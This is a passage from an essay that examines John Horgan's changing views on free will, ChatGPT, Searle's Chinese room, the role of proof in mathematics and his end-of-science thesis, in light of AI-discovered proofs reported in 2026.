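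The trick works only because of how free will is defined. Sapolsky denies that people could have deliberated differently, given their genes and their past, but not that they deliberate. The biologist Jerry Coyne had complained in *John Horgan* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011) that an earlier version of Horgan's case "assumes what he's trying to prove". Horgan admitted that he had overstated things a bit, and guessed that science would never settle the question. He also thought that free will comes in degrees and that a baby has none. He defended free will again on 11 November in *Free Will and the Could-You-Have-Chosen-Otherwise Gambit* (Horgan, 2023).

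Five days later, Horgan (2023) seemed to retract all of this in *Free Will and ChatGPT-Me*. The column starts from Larson's account, in which ChatGPT answers prompts by simple induction without understanding them, and so isn't intelligent or creative. Horgan then applies this account to himself, since he too receives prompts and produces "all-too-predictable responses" based on his past. His program runs on brain cells instead of silicon, but he thinks this makes no difference, just as a hockey stick is a hockey stick whether it is made of wood or aluminium. He concludes that his mind, which he calls ChatGPT-Me, is a program that generates columns in the style of John Horgan and has no real intelligence or free will.

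Horgan considers the objection that he has feelings and ChatGPT does not. He answers with the ideas of Robert Trivers, an evolutionary theorist who explained moral emotions by their usefulness to our ancestors. Someone who sees a girl maimed by a bomb feels pity and wants to help, without calculating that helping will improve their reputation and so their chances of having children. Natural selection has in effect already done that calculation. Horgan concludes that even our best feelings are "just algorithms in disguise".

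This answer fails because Trivers's theory may explain why people feel pity, but it does not show that they don't feel it. Horgan's own solipsism problem also counts against it, since the only mind he can be sure of is his own. He had also written on 5 November that consciousness is a prerequisite for free will. By that standard, he meets a requirement for free will that ChatGPT may not, however predictable his columns are.

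The comparison with ChatGPT also has a gap. Larson complained that its replies depend on past text, but also that it has no idea what the text is about. Horgan shows at most that his own writing depends on his past. A doctor's diagnosis depends on her training, and her colleagues can often predict it, but nobody infers that she doesn't understand the disease.

If the comparison holds, though, Horgan can't consistently believe that nothing that works by learned patterns is intelligent, that he works that way, and that he is intelligent. He gives up the belief that he is intelligent. It would be more sensible to give up the general claim about learned patterns, since we have far better evidence that people can think than that induction can't produce thought. On this reading, Larson's critique proves too much, because it would rule out intelligence in people as well as chatbots.

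That would remove one reason for denying that ChatGPT thinks, but it wouldn't show that it does. To put the machine on our level, someone would have to show that it resembles a brain in the ways that matter. Kosinski leans towards the view that it does. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that brains too consist of simple little mechanisms, and asked, "If a human brain can do it, why shouldn't a silicon brain do it?" The linguist Emily Bender objects to the whole comparison. In a February 2026 lecture summarised by Voices of VR, she argued that companies market AI with dehumanising tactics that rest on the metaphor of the brain as a computer. She has a point about the marketing, but the metaphor isn't false just because it helps companies sell AI.

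The hockey stick example also raises a problem for Horgan's older views. In 2020 he guessed that machines would always remain mere machines. If the material of a mind makes no difference, he needs another reason for that guess, and the column does not give one.

The column does not read as a considered change of mind. Horgan says these fears come to him "in the dead of night", though also in the morning, and he ends with a joke about authorship. He says he is writing to assert his independence from ChatGPT-Me, but then notes that ChatGPT-Me knows all about his love of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges and his habit of making assertions and taking them back, so it could have written the column too. His last line, "I don't know who is writing this sentence", echoes "Borges and I", in which Borges describes a private self who is slowly losing everything to the public figure called Borges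 and finally does not know which of them has written the page.

Denyse O'Leary took it more seriously in Mind Matters' *Once a Supporter, Science Writer Airs Doubts About Free Will* (2023). The outlet belongs to the Walter Bradley Center, which approaches AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and O'Leary blames Horgan's gloom on Darwin. She calls it special pleading to credit natural selection with compassion, and says that his worries "really have nothing to do with ChatGPT". She is right that the passage on Trivers would work as well without a chatbot. But the prompts and predictable responses come from Larson's description of ChatGPT, and she asserts that the human mind "has no history" without answering Trivers.

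Her headline was also premature, because by February 2024 Horgan was arguing for free will again, in a column that Mind Matters later quoted. He conceded that his thoughts might follow rules he could not see, but said his faith in free will consoled him.

### The Chinese room

Horgan's charge against himself resembles one that the philosopher John Searle made against computers in 1980. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses a manual to look up which characters to send back. His answers are so good that people outside think he understands the language. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, follows rules for manipulating symbols without knowing what they mean.

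Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the manual and did everything in his head, he still wouldn't understand a word. Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, doubts that the man can judge this, since his sense of not understanding arises in his own brain and not in the process he is carrying out. Other critics would put the program in a robot, so that its words connect to things it can see and handle. Searle thought that a camera would only supply more symbols. Harnad accepts Searle's argument against a machine that only exchanges text, but not against a robot.

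The thought experiment depends heavily on intuition. *AI prediction case study 3* lists the assumptions the experiment needs, including the belief that people, unlike the room, work with meanings. Horgan casts doubt on that belief in his November column.

Horgan had been moving in this direction since before ChatGPT. In Scientific American's *Quantum Mechanics, the Chinese Room Experiment and the Limits of Understanding*, which he reposted in March 2024, he wrote that people "can be pretty mindless too", even when they do quantum physics. In July 2023 he extended the point to mathematicians and scientists, saying that the more they let machines do their work, the more they resemble the man in the Chinese room. The resemblance is only partial. A physicist may apply the equations of quantum mechanics without knowing what they imply about reality, but she knows what a detector is and what its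 click means. A mathematician who can't follow a machine's proof may still understand what the theorem means.

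## Machines in mathematics and the views Horgan revised

Thirty years before he wrote about ChatGPT, Horgan first asked whether machines might replace mathematicians. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which says that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Horgan's boss at Scientific American then ordered him to write a long report on mathematics. He felt unqualified and tried to get out of it, but the article he wrote became one of the most disputed of his career.

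### The Death of Proof

A proof is a series of logical steps from a set of axioms to a conclusion. In *The Death of Proof*, Horgan (1993) argued that proof was losing its place as the standard of mathematical truth. Some proofs had become too long to check. The classification of finite simple groups filled nearly 15,000 pages, and the one person who reportedly grasped all of it had died the year before. Other proofs needed a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the claim that four colours are enough for any map to a prediction about some 2,000 maps, and a computer spent about 1,000 hours checking them. Other mathematicians were running experiments and drawing pictures on computers, and a few thought these could sometimes establish a truth better than a proof.

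In a sidebar, Horgan asked, "Will the great mathematicians of the next century be made of silicon?" This is a separate prediction, and it has the opposite implication for proof. Proof matters less if computers persuade people with pictures and experiments, but a computer that could do a great mathematician's work would produce more proofs.

The experts disagreed about what computers could achieve in mathematics. The entrepreneur Edward Fredkin had set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to devise a theorem with a "profound effect" on mathematics. David Mumford of Harvard, one of the judges, predicted that no program would win it: "Not now, not 100 years from now." The physicist Roger Penrose held that computers could never replace mathematicians. Ronald Graham of Bell Laboratories doubted that people had much of an advantage over computers, since humans had evolved for tasks like picking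 berries. But he thought it would be very discouraging if a computer proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and no human could understand the proof.

### The replies of 2019

The article drew furious letters. The mathematicians David Hoffman and Hermann Karcher took a subtler revenge by naming the "Horgan surface" after Horgan. Computer pictures had suggested that it was a minimal surface, one with the least possible area, like a soap film, but closer inspection revealed gaps. The name was a joke about trusting pictures. However, as Horgan noted in *The Horgan Surface and the Death of Proof* (2019), Hoffman and Karcher had not proved that the surface doesn't exist. Matthias Weber proved this in 1998.

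Horgan then asked several experts how his thesis had held up, and published their answers as *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also posted his reply on his blog as *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, told him that the last quarter century had "not been kind" to the thesis. Mathematicians had kept proving major theorems, including the Poincaré conjecture, and no looser method had displaced proof where a proof was available. He argues convincingly that the person who uses a looser method may know when to trust its results, but others who want to build on them usually don't. Lance Fortnow, whose work Horgan had covered in 1993, remarked in Computational Complexity's *QED* (2019) that traditional proofs had "somehow" survived the article.

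The experts did less well on silicon mathematicians. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit saw no evidence that software had come any closer since 1993 to competing with the best human experts. The mathematician Karl Dahlke compared computers to a cherry-picker that lifts people higher into the tree. He wrote that a human still had to pick the fruit, and he didn't expect that to change soon. Aaronson was more careful. He thought computers might someday replace humans in all of mathematical research, but by then might be able to replace science journalists too.

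Weber made the best forecast. He told Horgan that it was easy to imagine software becoming better than mathematicians at constructing proofs. He said this would avert the death of proof, but guessed that it would be a "Pyrrhic victory".

Horgan's title conceded the point about proof with a "maybe", and he never disowned the article. Horgan (2024) wrote on 12 July in *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"* that he had no regrets and that the trends he had reported were accelerating. The use of computers was accelerating, but any decline in the standing of proof was not.

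### What Horgan changed in 2023

The column *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* exists in two versions. The first appeared in Scientific American and almost certainly predates ChatGPT, since Horgan stopped writing for the magazine in 2022. He posted the second on his own site on 4 July 2023. Most of the text is the same, so the differences show fairly precisely how ChatGPT changed his opinion.

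Both versions quote Aaronson's remark about science journalists. In the earlier one, Horgan answered, "Wait, science journalism? Never!" In July 2023 he cut the joke and wrote that "now, post-ChatGPT, it seems like a prophesy". He had first written that if machines can replace mathematicians, "they probably will". He now found it "pretty clear that machines are already replacing human mathematicians", as they had replaced bank tellers, travel agents and cashiers. He dropped drivers from the earlier list of displaced workers. He also wrote that mathematicians' wishes "are moot", having earlier written that they "might be moot".

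He added no evidence for any of this. Neither version describes a theorem that an AI had proved or a mathematician who had lost a job to one. The main example in both is Lean, a proof assistant from Microsoft that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. It does not replace the person who finds the proof. The phrase "already replacing" was therefore wrong, or at least very premature, in July 2023. Horgan had seen ChatGPT do something like his own job, and he seems to have assumed that mathematicians were in the same position.

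His deeper worry was that machines would give us results without insight. Mathematicians had a good reason to want proof assistants, because ten years of conferences had failed to settle whether Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed 2012 proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, was correct. But Horgan had reported in 1993 on an early plan for a computer-checked library of all mathematics. Its planners promised in a manifesto that people could build on its results "without the need for minute comprehension of the details". They considered this a benefit, but it is more or less what Horgan feared. In 2023 he argued that the main goal of modern science is power, and that hardly anyone minds not understanding physics as long as it provides smartphones and hydrogen bombs. He imagined an AI that finds a unified theory of physics that not even the string theorist Edward Witten can understand.

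This conflates two kinds of ignorance. Nearly everyone already depends on physics they don't understand, which does no harm to insight as long as some physicists understand it, but a theory that nobody understood would be something new.

Horgan took much of the worry from Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, who sees mathematics as "a free, creative activity" that people pursue for its own sake, like art. Harris fears that tools like Lean will encourage people to see mathematics as a product instead of "a way of being human", though he does not object to machines as such and points out that mathematicians have used the abacus for millennia. If he is right about what mathematics is, a machine that proves theorems cannot replace mathematicians, just as a car cannot replace runners. But mathematicians need funding, and Harris himself notes that funders such as Google and the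 National Security Agency value mathematics mainly for its applications. They may not care whether people or machines supply those.

### AI proofs in 2026

Machines have since proved theorems that matter greatly to mathematicians. One is the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. If an idealised circular ripple, one metre in radius and a tenth of a millimetre wide, travels inward, all its energy arrives in a tiny spot at the centre. The ring had roughly 10,000 times the area of the spot, and energy is proportional to the square of the height, so the wave becomes about 100 times taller. But this spike lasts only as long as the ripple takes to cross its own width, about a ten-thousandth of the time it took to reach the centre. A wave can therefore be extremely concentrated at a single instant but is much less concentrated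 over a longer period. The conjecture gives a precise limit on the concentration over such a period, whatever the shape of the starting wave.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof that, among other things, settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. The conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn through every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and a formal version in Lean, which had been ready one day after the discovery. In 2019 Aaronson explained that few people used such formal proofs because they yielded almost no new insight and took a huge amount of time to write, which is now much less of an obstacle.

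Proof is therefore thriving, and Weber's forecast has largely come true. Computers have even helped the four-colour theorem, which, according to Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era*, stayed in an intermediate state after 1976 until the proof assistant Coq helped to settle it in 2005. Mumford's "not 100 years from now" looks badly wrong after 33 years. A strict judge could still withhold Fredkin's prize, though, because Sogge devised the statement and the machine only proved it.

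Half of Graham's scene has also come about, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI in November 2026. The other half, in which no human can understand the machine's proof, doesn't describe the recent results in Fortnow's field. In October 2026 an AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem always grows exponentially. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days, which they could hardly have done without understanding the AI's argument.

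In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, which suggests what is left for mathematicians. It is odd to credit people with authorship of ideas they didn't have, but *Mathematics is not rational really*, from Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, argues that pure reason can't settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social construction.

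Machines can prove theorems, and on some hard problems they do it better than any living mathematician. They haven't replaced mathematicians, who still pose many of the questions and explain the answers to one another, though no one knows how long that will last. But Horgan's image of a factory where a few technicians watch the robots is no longer a silly picture of how some of this research works.

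His fear about insight may also come true in a way he did not describe, because people may be able to understand each proof but not have time to understand them all. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, Aaronson mentioned an AI-assisted result that would have been among the best of 2025, and admitted that he had almost forgotten it within days.

### Doubts about the end of science

On 20 November 2023, four days after "Free Will and ChatGPT-Me" and at the end of ChatGPT's first year, Horgan published *My Doubts about The End of Science*. He took it from his book *My Quantum Experiment*. It describes early 2021, when he was nine months into learning the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and is not a response to AI.

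Horgan's thesis had assumed that science has already given us an essentially accurate map of reality. Quantum mechanics works superbly, but experts can't agree on what it tells us about matter, space or the mind. Horgan had once called it the "firm foundation" of particle physics, but physics now reminded him of a house of cards, and he thought it might be ripe for a revolution. He also wondered whether its theories were true or only calculating devices for predicting experimental results.

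He took these doubts to an online discussion group run by the Harvard physicist Jacob Barandes. Several members suggested that AIs running on quantum computers might solve problems too hard for humans, such as unifying physics or explaining how matter makes minds. Horgan replied that he had covered such possibilities in his book's last chapter, in which a godlike computer fails to explain why anything exists. This is a poor answer, because the group had asked about physics and minds, and those problems might have solutions even if the question of why anything exists does not.

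Whether AI could refute the thesis depends on which of Horgan's reasons for it are correct. In 2026 Horgan listed the limits on science as physical, economic, political and cognitive. AI bears directly on the cognitive limits, and perhaps on the economic ones if it makes research cheaper. The proofs of 2026 show that a machine can solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades, so in mathematics at least, some of the difficulty came from human cognitive limits. But the reason Horgan has always stressed most is that few great truths about nature remain to be found. If that is correct, AI can't find many either. A theorem about waves is not a discovery about nature, so he could accept all of these proofs without giving up his thesis.

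Suppose a machine produced a theory that replaced quantum mechanics and predicted experiments better, but nobody could say what it meant. Horgan said in 1997 that people who ask only whether a model works have drifted into engineering, and by that standard he could refuse to count the theory as a scientific achievement. But he counts quantum mechanics among science's greatest achievements, even though he suspects that it too is only a calculating device, so he would have to count the new theory as well.

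Horgan's doubts did not last. On 26 February 2026 he wrote that his gloomy book "wasn't gloomy enough" and that applied science seemed to be stalling as well. In May he defended the book to a group of amateur astronomers in Princeton, and in *Ultracrepidarianism and The End of Science* he said he had no regrets.

### Horgan on AI since 2024

Horgan's opinions on AI have hardened since 2023, and he has written about it far more often. His index lists more than a dozen columns on AI between October 2025 and October 2026, from "The Singularity Cult" to "Does AI Get Horny?". In July 2024 his tone was still fairly mild. He wrote that artificial mathematicians might produce proofs humans can't understand, which he found depressing, but he was happy that humans were still discovering new mathematical objects.

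In his February 2026 column, Horgan asked whether the surge of AI demolishes his end-of-science thesis. He admitted that he had not foreseen how quickly the public would embrace AI, but he doubted that it would lead to cures for cancer and schizophrenia or answers to cosmic mysteries. He called AI "catastrophic for the whole enterprise of serious intellectual inquiry", because scientists use it to churn out papers and students use it for nearly everything.

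These may be good reasons to dislike AI, but they have little bearing on whether it can make discoveries. A tool can lower the average quality of research and still produce a few great results. Students also differ in how much of their thinking they leave to AI. In *ChatGPT*, posted on what appears to be the blog of Horgan's seminar, Caputo (2026) describes reading a machine's solution to a physics problem only as far as the first step he hadn't thought of, then trying again by himself.

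By the summer, Horgan had stopped talking to chatbots on principle. On 24 June, in *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI*, Horgan (2026) called AI the biggest science story of his career and said he loathed it. He planned to study the mathematics of machine learning from a book, without AI's help. This was a striking change from 2023, when he told the chatbot Pi that it explained things better than the human experts he knew. He knew his friends might compare him to the men who refused to look through Galileo's telescope, but he preferred to compare himself to a journalist who reports on opioid addiction without taking opioids.

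Each comparison fits a different question. A journalist can report on the harm chatbots do to other people without using one, just as a journalist can report on heroin without trying it. But Horgan also makes claims about what AI can and can't discover, and to support those he has to look at what it produces, or at least at careful tests by people who have.

Horgan answered the objection that AI was solving problems in mathematics, biology and physics. He granted that it might help "a few good scientists discover a few things", but said it also helps fools and frauds. If the signal grows linearly and the noise exponentially, he argued, the signal must eventually become undetectable. The arithmetic is right. If a field starts with 100 good papers and 100 bad ones a year, and the good ones increase by ten each year while the bad ones double, then after ten years it produces 200 good papers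 and 102,400 bad ones a year, or one good paper in about 500.

However, he gave no evidence that discoveries grow only linearly, and his conclusion also depends on readers having to wade through bad papers to find good ones. In mathematics, a proof assistant can automatically reject invalid proofs if someone has stated the theorem correctly in its language, though it can't identify which valid proofs are worth reading. Medicine has no such filter, so his hypothesis is much more worrying there. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture came four months after Horgan wrote this, and "a few things" is a poor description of a result like that.

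The book softened Horgan's view a little. On 18 July 2026 he conceded that AI was cool and could be useful, and wrote that he was in awe of the people who invented it, but he still feared that its net effect would be catastrophic. He dismissed the idea of superintelligent robots destroying humanity as "sci-fi bullshit", without giving an argument. As in 2023, he worried instead about what rich and powerful people would do with AI.

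Horgan's example of AI's usefulness came from his son, who runs a tree-care business. When the son's dump truck broke down, ChatGPT suggested three possible fixes, and the first one worked. Horgan called this impressive. This is only one anecdote, and truck repairs are often discussed online. But working out what is probably wrong with a truck is abduction, and Larson had said ChatGPT lacked the common sense for that.
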